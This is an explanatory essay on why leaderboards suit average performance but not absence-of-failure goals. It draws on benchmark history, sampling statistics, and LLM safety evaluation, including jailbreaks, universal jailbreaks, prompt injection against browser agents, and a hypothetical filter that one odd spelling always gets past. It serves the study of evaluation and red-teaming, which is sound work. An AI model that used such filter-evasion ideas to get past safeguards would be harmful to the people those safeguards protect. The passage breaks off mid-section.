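# Do leaderboards and prize contests suit problems where success means the absence of failure?

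## Leaderboards, and problems where success means no failure

A leaderboard is a public ranking of entries by their score on a benchmark, which is a fixed task with a data set and a scoring rule. Both are standard tools in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples. In MNIST, one of the best-known benchmarks, a program receives a small grey image of a handwritten digit and has to name the digit. Its score is the share of test images it names correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), and researchers now regard MNIST as solved. Harder benchmarks have replaced it, and climbing their leaderboards has been "the main way machine learning advances", according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

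A prize contest adds money, which its organisers pay for the best entry or for breaking a target. Whom they pay affects what the contest produces. In a builders' contest, entrants submit designs such as ciphers or image classifiers, and judges pick the best one, which gives a comparison between designs. In an attackers' contest, the organisers supply the systems and pay whoever finds the most failures, or the most serious, which gives a list of known failures. An open challenge offers a reward to anyone who breaks a single fixed target, such as a lock or an encrypted message. It may well produce no breaks, and somebody then has to decide what that result means.

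A digit reader that gets one image in 770 wrong is still useful for sorting post. A lock that opens for one key in 770 is a bad lock, because a burglar can bring 770 keys. The lock poses an absence-of-failure problem: its maker has solved it only if no case in a stated set makes the lock fail. Call the set S. The claim to establish is then

*for every case x in S, the system does not fail on x.*

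A single counterexample refutes this. A list of successes proves it only if the list covers all of S, or if a proof covers the cases nobody tried. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". They wrote that it is hard to show that a system meets this requirement, because the designer must have anticipated every possible threat. Ordinary use rarely reveals a gap, since ordinary users do not look for improper ways in.

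Testing every case in S is rarely possible, even when S is finite. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) gives the example of a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be correct because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". This is too strong when the set is small enough to test completely, such as the 10,000 settings of a four-dial bicycle lock. For larger sets, he proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure, as a proof of correctness does.

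Benchmarks are still useful here as a source of counterexamples. Bertram and Geiping (2026), in *NESSiE*, wrote a set of deliberately easy tests of whether a language model protects information and access as it should. They argue that a model must pass every test before anyone deploys it, but that passing is not enough. The leading models they tested fell short of 100% with no attacker involved. By this standard those models are not ready to deploy, though a perfect score would not have shown that they were.

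### Averages and maxima

Let *f* be a system, *x* a case, *y* the right answer to it, and ℓ a loss that is 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not. Average performance is the expected loss over a distribution D, which describes how often each case turns up:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Worst-case performance is the largest loss anywhere in the set:

$$W(f) = \max_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(f(x),y)$$

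With this loss, R is the failure rate. W is 0 if the system never fails on S and 1 otherwise. A worst-case guarantee is a justified claim that W is 0.

A benchmark score estimates R. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the estimate is good if the test items played no part in building the system, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough. A few hundred or a few thousand items are often enough. Sampling helps far less with W. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. That rare failure moves W from 0 to 1 but changes R by only one billionth. A tester who tries a million random cases has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

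Computing W exactly is infeasible for most systems of practical interest, so researchers bound it from above and below. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A working attack gives a lower bound on how bad the failures can be, and a certificate, meaning a machine-checkable proof that no failure exists within stated limits, gives an upper bound. Suppose a classifier gets 100 unaltered photographs right, and an attacker may then alter each one slightly, within set limits. If the known attacks fool the classifier on 30 and certificates cover 50, nobody knows about the other 20. The classifier's robust accuracy, the share of photographs it still gets right under such attacks, is then between 50% and 70%.

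Robust accuracy takes the worst case for each photograph and then averages over the photographs. Schwinn and colleagues report that in image classification, there is a large gap between the robustness estimated with attacks and the robustness guaranteed by certificates, and that most certification methods did not scale to large data sets. They expect language models to be harder still. Evaluation therefore relies mostly on attacks.

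Research on testing AI systems is also split between averages and extremes. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers on the subject. Benchmarking papers mostly report aggregate scores to compare systems, while safety evaluation papers more often look for extreme cases to provide assurance. Safety evaluators commonly use red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for a system's failures as an attacker would.

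### What the attacker may do

Nobody can check a claim of "no failures" unless it states the limits on the attacker. An attacker without limits always wins, for instance by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, or by changing the numbers inside the classifier. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness without stated limits is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false.

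The limits belong in a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may do and wants. For a malware scanner, the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, and the opposite error, flagging a harmless program, may not count. For images, a common rule limits how much any single pixel may change. Security researchers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, and assume that the attacker knows the whole design except for some small secret, such as a key, that the defender can easily replace. The threat model also applies to critics. If a designer claims robustness to changes up to a certain size, an attack with larger changes may be worth knowing about, but it does not disprove the claim.

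A proof of security also covers only attacks that fit its assumptions. DFC, a cipher entered in the US government's contest for a new encryption standard, came with a proof of security against some forms of attack. Other researchers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher in ways that the proof's assumptions didn't cover, as the standards agency NIST recorded in its *Status Report on the First Round* (1999). DFC's designers granted that a cipher of this type has to be secure even without the component that the proof was about, but maintained that the proof added something. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues more generally that every formal proof of security assumes limits on what an attacker can do, and that people discover a wrong assumption about those limits when somebody breaks the system.

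The relevant test of a defence is an adaptive attack within the threat model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how the defence works, and limited only by the threat model. Ready-made attacks are a poor substitute because their makers tuned them against older defences. If the designer changes the defence after the test, the attacker gets to adapt the attack again.

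Testers often summarise such trials as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the system fail. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce something its makers trained it to refuse. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a jailbreak that yields unsafe text is not equivalent to an attack that makes an AI agent send an unauthorised email. Both could have a success rate of 5%. The survey therefore asks evaluators to state the asset under protection, the attacker's goal, the allowed actions and what counts as success. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends jointly on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the testers' sampling method, and so is not a property of the model. The rate can change while the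 model stays the same, and a low rate may result from a strong defence or a weak attack.

### Two filters

Suppose a company has to choose between two filters that block harmful requests before they reach its chatbot. On a benchmark of such requests, filter A misses 1 in 1,000, but an attacker can find a request it misses at will, perhaps because one odd spelling always gets through. Filter B misses 20 in 1,000, but its errors are random on each attempt, so nobody can predict which requests it will miss, and a request that got through once will probably be blocked the next time.

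| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark requests stopped | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| Attacker's chance of success on the first attempt | 100% | 2% |
| Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | 100% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one success in 114 attempts | 100% | 90% |

A leaderboard that ranks by average score puts A first because A makes a twentieth as many errors as B. But an attacker would much rather face A. If the company closes an account after ten refused requests, B stops about four such attackers in five and A stops none.

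B does not solve an absence-of-failure problem either. An attacker who can keep opening accounts will get through before long, with better than even odds by the thirty-fifth attempt. The maximum W is 1 for both filters, so both fail under the worst-case formula, which on its own does not rank B above A. They differ in how hard their failures are to find, which depends on the threat model, meaning the attacker's knowledge and budget. The difference also depends on the assumption that B's errors are fresh. If they stayed in the same places, the attacker would need to search only once and could then reuse the find or pass it on, and B would become a worse version of A.

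Real filters can be weaker than their scores suggest, even before anyone looks for their weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) evaluates ten of them. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly, but only 33.8% of the new prompts, which did not come from public data sets. Memorised test material is one possible explanation. Whatever the cause, the 85.3% average applies only to that test set's mix of prompts, and an attacker chooses a different mix.

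### Short of a guarantee

A low failure rate in ordinary use does not establish worst-case safety. Filter A has a very low failure rate R when D is the set of requests that ordinary users send, but hardly any of those users are trying to get a harmful request through.

Another goal is a tolerable expected loss, which depends on how many attackers will try, how often they succeed, and how much damage each success does. Wagner (2021), in *Security Principles*, teaches students that no system withstands every attack, and that it makes no sense to buy a $10,000 firewall to protect trade secrets worth $1,000. Herley mentions having used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years. An attacker could have guessed it, but as far as Herley noticed, none did. Weighing expected loss works well for a shopping account, but much less well where one successful attack would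 be intolerable or where nobody can estimate how many people will try.

Many real safety goals lie somewhere between these and a full guarantee. One example is preventing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and an AI agent that reads it carries them out. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using automated red-teaming to find and patch such attacks on the company's browser agent before outsiders exploit them. OpenAI wrote in the same post, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Its stated aim, also quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*, is to keep reducing real-world risk over time.

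The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks another in-between goal. It looks for universal jailbreaks, single reusable attacks that get a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, its testers had found one in every system they examined, so every system had failed by the strict standard. But the expert time they needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A developer who cannot rule out failures can still try to make them harder to find, and a contest might be able to measure how much harder.

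A ranking or prize records how entrants did on the cases that were tested. The question is when those results are good evidence about untested cases, where a single failure would disprove the claim that there are none.

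## Why leaderboards work for average performance

When the goal is a low average failure rate, results on tested cases can be very good evidence about untested ones. The common task method is the usual way to use this evidence. An organiser defines a task, publishes data for building systems, and withholds a test set, or at least its answers. Research groups submit entries, and a program scores them all by a rule the organiser fixed beforehand. Many well-known benchmarks, including MNIST, use a looser version in which the answers are public and the organisers trust researchers not to train on them.

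### An answer to John Pierce

In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of an IBM speech researcher, Liberman (2010) traces the method to a funding collapse. John R. Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation research. Three years later, he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" because nobody had learned anything definite from it.

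According to Liberman, the letter did even more damage than the report. For about a decade, most American companies and universities either stopped working on speech recognition or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary spoken by one known person.

Jelinek's group at IBM kept working on the general problem. It compared algorithms on fixed training and test material with an automatic score, which directly addressed Pierce's complaint. If a change to the program lowers the error rate on the same test, the researchers have learned something, even if they can't yet explain it. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted the idea and made research groups compete with each other, as well as algorithms. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) writes that no other sort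 of programme could have got funding in America at the time.

Many researchers complained at first that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But newcomers could join easily, because the task and the data were ready, and DARPA could point to steady progress when it had no successful product to show. Liberman credits the method with letting a great many small improvements accumulate over several decades, until speech recognition and machine translation became usable without any major breakthrough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also credits strong multiyear funding, larger data sets and faster computers in its preview of a history by Liberman and Wayne.

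### What a hidden test estimates

A held-out test works like an opinion poll. If a system's true failure rate is R and the test has n items drawn at random from the same source, the measured rate will typically miss R by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

and in 19 tests out of 20 it will land within about twice that distance. With 100 items the margin is at most 10 percentage points either way, with 1,000 it is about 3, and with 10,000 about 1. The number of cases that nobody tested does not appear in the formula. Ten thousand random multiplications would pin down the average failure rate of Dijkstra's circuit to within a point, although they are a minute fraction of its 2<sup>54</sup> cases.

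One test can also serve many entrants, provided that they all fix their systems before they see any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. The chance that the test misjudges at least one of k such systems by more than ε is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The chance that at least one score is far from its true value grows only in proportion to the number of systems scored, but it shrinks exponentially as test items are added. With 10,000 items, an organiser could score a million systems and still have about a 97% chance that every score is within 3 percentage points of its true value.

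In practice, researchers look at their score, change something and submit again. The system then depends on the test items, and the bound no longer applies. In an extreme case, an entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. About half of the lists score above 50% by luck, usually by less than a percentage point. The entrant keeps those, reverses every answer in the rest, and takes the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 lists. The combined list will get about 60% on this test, but the same method will get 50% on any new one.

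Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, guards against this by limiting how often entrants may submit and by rounding the scores. It also bases the final ranking on a part of the test data that it doesn't use for the public scores. Even so, Blum and Hardt show that the possible error in the public scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, and entrants have often reported on Kaggle's forums that public scores were inflated.

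### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By the late 2010s, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers on the same two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If reusing a test makes its scores misleading, the effect should have appeared in these two. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets, copying the original process as closely as they could. They drew images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Students had labelled the first version of CIFAR-10, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new one. For ImageNet, the team hired workers through the same crowdsourcing site. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and the team ran classifiers from a decade of research on both the old and new sets.

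Every classifier did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equal to about five years of progress. Yet the order hardly changed, as some of the ImageNet results show:

| Classifier | Accuracy, original test | Accuracy, new test | Rank, original test | Rank, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
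| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 BN | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The newest classifiers lost the least accuracy on the new tests. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier feedback to exploit. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test went with a gain of 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the classifiers scored almost exactly as they had on the old ImageNet test.

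A small difference in how people filtered photographs moved absolute accuracy by more than ten points, but the ranking changed much less. PNASNet and NASNet tied on the new test, with a margin of error of about a point, and swapped places. The old leaderboard was a good guide to whether a classifier belonged near the top or the bottom, but not to which of the top four was best.

### Why rankings are sturdier than scores

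Leaderboards work partly because all entrants take the same test. Harder photographs lower every classifier's score, so much of the shift cancels when two classifiers are compared. Bad luck in the draw of items also cancels to the extent that the classifiers fail on the same ones. Suppose two classifiers each get 80% of 10,000 items right. If their failures are unrelated, the measured difference between their scores has a standard error of 0.57 points. If one is right and the other wrong on only a tenth of the items, the standard error is 0.32 points.

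Moritz Hardt's explanation concerns feedback. He and Avrim Blum pointed out that a leaderboard only has to track the best submission so far, which is easier than scoring every submission accurately. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² systems if each may depend on the scores before it. Tracking only the best score avoids that limit.

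Their method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it is a clear improvement. The organiser chooses a step, say 2 points. If a submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than the step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. The entrant with the coin flips would then keep seeing 50%. One list of coin flips has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of beating 50% by more than 2 points on 10,000 questions, so even 1,000 lists have only about a 3% chance of changing the published score.

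The proof works by counting what an entrant can learn. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so with a step of η there can be only about 1/η improvements. A list of when these came, and what the scores were, describes all the feedback the entrant ever received. Because the list is short, the feedback could have led the entrant to only a limited number of different systems, and the bound for systems fixed in advance covers all of them at once. With a suitable step, the error in the best score is, up to a constant factor, at most

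$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

which grows far more slowly with the number of submissions k than the square root does. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can push the error below the order of √(log k / n).

On real submissions from a Kaggle contest, the Ladder gave almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own rules. It did no harm there, but there was little overfitting for it to prevent. The simplest version tracks each team separately and assumes that nobody enters under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.

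In academic research, a new method customarily has to beat the state of the art to justify itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this custom the "iron rule", a phrase they take from Hardt. If researchers pay attention only to new records, the field learns very little about the test set from thousands of experiments. That would help explain why a decade of reuse did so little harm to the ImageNet ranking. It can't be the whole explanation, since a researcher who tunes a system on public test data sees every score, including the unpublished ones.

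### Criticisms of the measurements

A ranking can be reliable and still rank systems on the wrong thing. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to benchmarks that people treat as tests of general ability. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, has "general language understanding" in its full name. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the world. They argue that any data set is finite and specific, and that the people who built these benchmarks used whatever tasks were easily available when they should have based them on a theory of vision or language. They also cite Kiri Wagstaff's earlier complaint that many researchers had sought the best classifier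 of irises or mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

They think claims of general ability bring back the glamour and deceit that Pierce attacked. (They call him Wendell Pierce, and the words they attribute to him come from a later retelling.) In their position paper, they argue from cases and do not measure how far the rankings mislead.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) found that, on several popular benchmarks, choosing different tasks could significantly change which methods looked better, and often did. A method may therefore win partly because its strengths happen to suit the chosen tasks. This is compatible with the ImageNet result, where the ranking held, because Recht and colleagues drew new items but kept the same task.

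Other critics have looked at how entrants behave. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks language models by the votes of visitors, who type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models.

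Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the winner's score. If 27 versions were equally good, and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality, so some of the winner's advantage would be genuine. But Singh and colleagues note that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

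The same companies also received more data. By the study's estimates, Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights got 29.7% between them. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Because the prompts are similar, that gain alone doesn't show that the model improved at other uses. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. They disclose this, and most of their evidence consists of counts that others could check.

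A developer can also cheat more directly by training on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's component test sets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They used the scores of 22 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The number depends heavily on how the organiser combines the results. The table gives it for the median model.

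| Rule for combining results | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The average win rate is the share of models that a model equals or beats on a task, averaged over all the tasks. It resists rigging because a perfect score on one task adds only one task's worth of wins, however large the lead. But a model already near the top can reach first place by cheating on far fewer tasks than a weaker one. Under plain averaging, 14% of the MMLU models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer. This calculation favours the cheat, because it assumes full marks on every task trained on and no losses elsewhere. Another drawback of the win rate is that adding or removing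 one model can change the order of two others. Partly for that reason, the organisers of HELM, a set of language-model tests, used average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of benchmarks concede much of this. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, worry that evaluation can turn into "mindless metrics" and that papers now get published for their numbers, with little insight or explanation. But they remember that the alternative was debate without content, decided by the highest-paid person's opinion. They would rather improve the metrics, borrowing tests of reliability and validity from psychology, than do without them.

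Freiesleben and Zezulka answer the complaint about generality by separating the claims that people base on a score. An ImageNet score can support a claim about new photographs from the same source. A claim about other collections of photographs needs evidence that the results carry over, and a claim about image classification in general also needs an argument that ImageNet represents it. On this view, the objection limits what a score can support but does not make the score worthless. Raji and colleagues would probably accept most of this, since they do not deny that benchmarks are useful, and they describe the early speech and translation tasks as practical and tightly scoped.

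The gaming has remedies too. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to set a public limit on how many private versions can be tested at once, for example three. They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out unfinished models. In December 2024, after Cohere's researchers raised the matter, the organisers had already promised to sample models more equally, but the researchers say they continued to see disparities.

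The best evidence for leaderboards comes from outside the benchmarks. People dictate messages and read machine translations every day. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in a Nobel Prize for models that predict the structure of proteins. The models had far outperformed earlier methods in CASP, a prediction contest that has run since 1994. In these fields, better scores went with results that people wanted for their own sake.

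### Five conditions

The successes and the complaints together suggest five conditions under which a leaderboard serves its goal. Average performance often meets them, though never automatically.

1. *The score estimates the thing wanted.* A post office that wants few misread envelopes can test digit readers on a random sample of its own envelopes, and the sampling formula gives the margin of error. The condition fails when people take a score on a few convenient data sets as a measure of general ability.

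2. *The test does not react to the entrant.* People do not change their handwriting to defeat a particular digit reader, so yesterday's envelopes are a fair guide to tomorrow's. Spam filters are a harder case because spammers rewrite their messages to get past them, and rankings of defences against deliberate attack have the same difficulty.

3. *Picking the top entry does not pick for errors in the score.* The winner of a noisy contest is usually lucky as well as good. With a large test and limited feedback the luck is worth a point or so, and a fresh test set can check it. Mistakes are also cheap when the goal is a good average: if luck decides between two close entries, the organiser ends up with a system almost as good as the best. Private testing with selective publication breaks this condition because it lets a company collect lucky scores.

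4. *Small gains add up to the goal.* A dictation program that mishears one word fewer in a hundred is already slightly more useful, and the next improvement can build on it. If the error rate falls by a tenth every year, an error rate of 40% becomes about 5% after twenty years. No single year's work has to solve the problem.

5. *The work the score rewards is the work the goal needs.* For dictation, almost anything that lowers the error rate on representative speech also helps users, whether it is more data or a better algorithm. Elsewhere the two can separate. Netflix paid $1 million for the best predictions of its customers' film ratings and never put the winning algorithm into service. A leaderboard can also draw too many researchers to a few data sets, leaving other necessary work undone.

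## What a test record without failures shows

A leaderboard is useful only if its scores estimate the quality its organizers want. If they want a system that never fails, the best possible score is a clean record, meaning the system passed every test. A short calculation from a clean record gives an upper limit on the system's failure rate.

Let p be the chance that the system fails on any one trial. Suppose that the trials are independent, and that they come from the same source as the cases that matter. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find an upper limit for p, set this chance to 5%:

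$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After n trials without a failure, a tester can put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure in n trials at least 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, and the approximation log(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p.

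Tests of language models are far smaller than that. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) that the usual sets of harmful prompts contain 100 to 500 items, and that some researchers use as few as 40. A perfect score on 500 prompts is compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%, and a perfect score on 40 with a rate of about 7%.

### Many tries

A rate of 0.6% may sound low, but an attacker can usually try more than once. The chance of at least one failure in k independent tries is one minus the chance of none:

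$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Failure rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

By the rule of three, 600 clean trials put the failure rate below about 0.5%. If the true rate is just under that limit, somebody with 1,000 tries is almost certain to see a failure. Ordinary use adds up in the same way. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day and produces something harmful once in a million. That makes one harmful answer a day on average. (They also give 1 as the probability of at least one such answer, but on any given day it is about 63%.)

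### Ultra-high reliability

The lower the tolerable failure rate, the more testing without failures is needed to demonstrate it. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. This is an application of the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the developer changed the software during that time, it would have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

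Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies side by side would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 copies would cut it to 114 years. Such targets are reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

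Each bug that testers fix lowers a program's failure rate, and a curve fitted to these drops might show how many more fixes the program needs, but finding the remaining bugs can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli fitted such curves to data from six programs. In one of them, the failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. According to the curve, the program would reach its target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so the rare ones remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

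Redundancy looks more promising, but how much it helps depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But an input that makes one version fail is often a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that testers can't check independence at the level they need, because joint failures are as rare as the failures they are trying to rule out. The same problem applies to layered safeguards on a chatbot. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in 1,000 will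 together miss one in a million only if the requests that get past one filter are no harder than average for the other.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should expect after t hours without a failure. If the observer started with no opinion about the failure rate, in a particular formal sense, the chance of another s hours without failure is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

This gives even odds that the system will last as long again, and about a 9% chance that it will last ten times as long. Anyone who claims much more must have had good reasons before the test began. A proof of correctness might provide them, within its assumptions. A good track record helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded on all ten systems it produced, and the observer again started with no opinion, the next system has an 11/12 chance of succeeding.

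Very reliable software does exist. Telephone switches in the Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned how reliable such products were by watching many copies in use, when it was too late to decide whether to release them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

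### Where the calculation breaks down

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same source as the requests the filter will face in use. Attackers break that assumption because they don't pick requests at random. Filter A, in the earlier example, misses one benchmark request in 1,000 because one odd spelling always gets through. It has about a 61% chance of a perfect score on a random set of 500 requests. An attacker who knows the spelling succeeds every time, so p is 0.001 for the test but 1 for the attack.

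Trials in a test set are often not independent either. Beyer and colleagues note that common sets of harmful prompts are highly repetitive. Suppose a set has 300 prompts, made by filling in each of 30 templates in ten ways, and a model always handles all ten versions of a template alike. The tester then has only 30 independent trials, so the upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect score is about 10%, rather than the 1% obtained by applying the rule of three to all 300 prompts.

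Dependence between attempts can also help the defender once a system is in use. If one request in 200 always gets a harmful answer and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 0.5%. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 0.5% chance of getting a harmful answer, because repeating it adds nothing, while one who picks a new request at random each time has a chance of about 99%.

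Real language models fall between these extremes. Angell and colleagues gave 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models that had been through safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so the usual test missed a difference between the two models that appeared with repeated sampling.

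These percentages depend on the program that judged the answers. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then by the k-tries formula a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries. Some of the rise may therefore come from the program's errors.

Failure rates also leave out severity, so a piece of unsafe text and an unauthorised email count the same. A tester can still use the rule of three by applying it separately to each kind of failure, but the worst kinds usually have the fewest test cases.

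A clean record applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time again.

### Forecasting rare failures

If nobody can run enough trials, perhaps each trial can yield more information. A single answer is either harmful or harmless, but each request has a probability of producing a harmful answer, which may be tiny without being zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimates this probability for each request and uses the highest values to predict the worst case in a much larger set of requests.

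The method converts each request's probability of a harmful answer, p, into a risk score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

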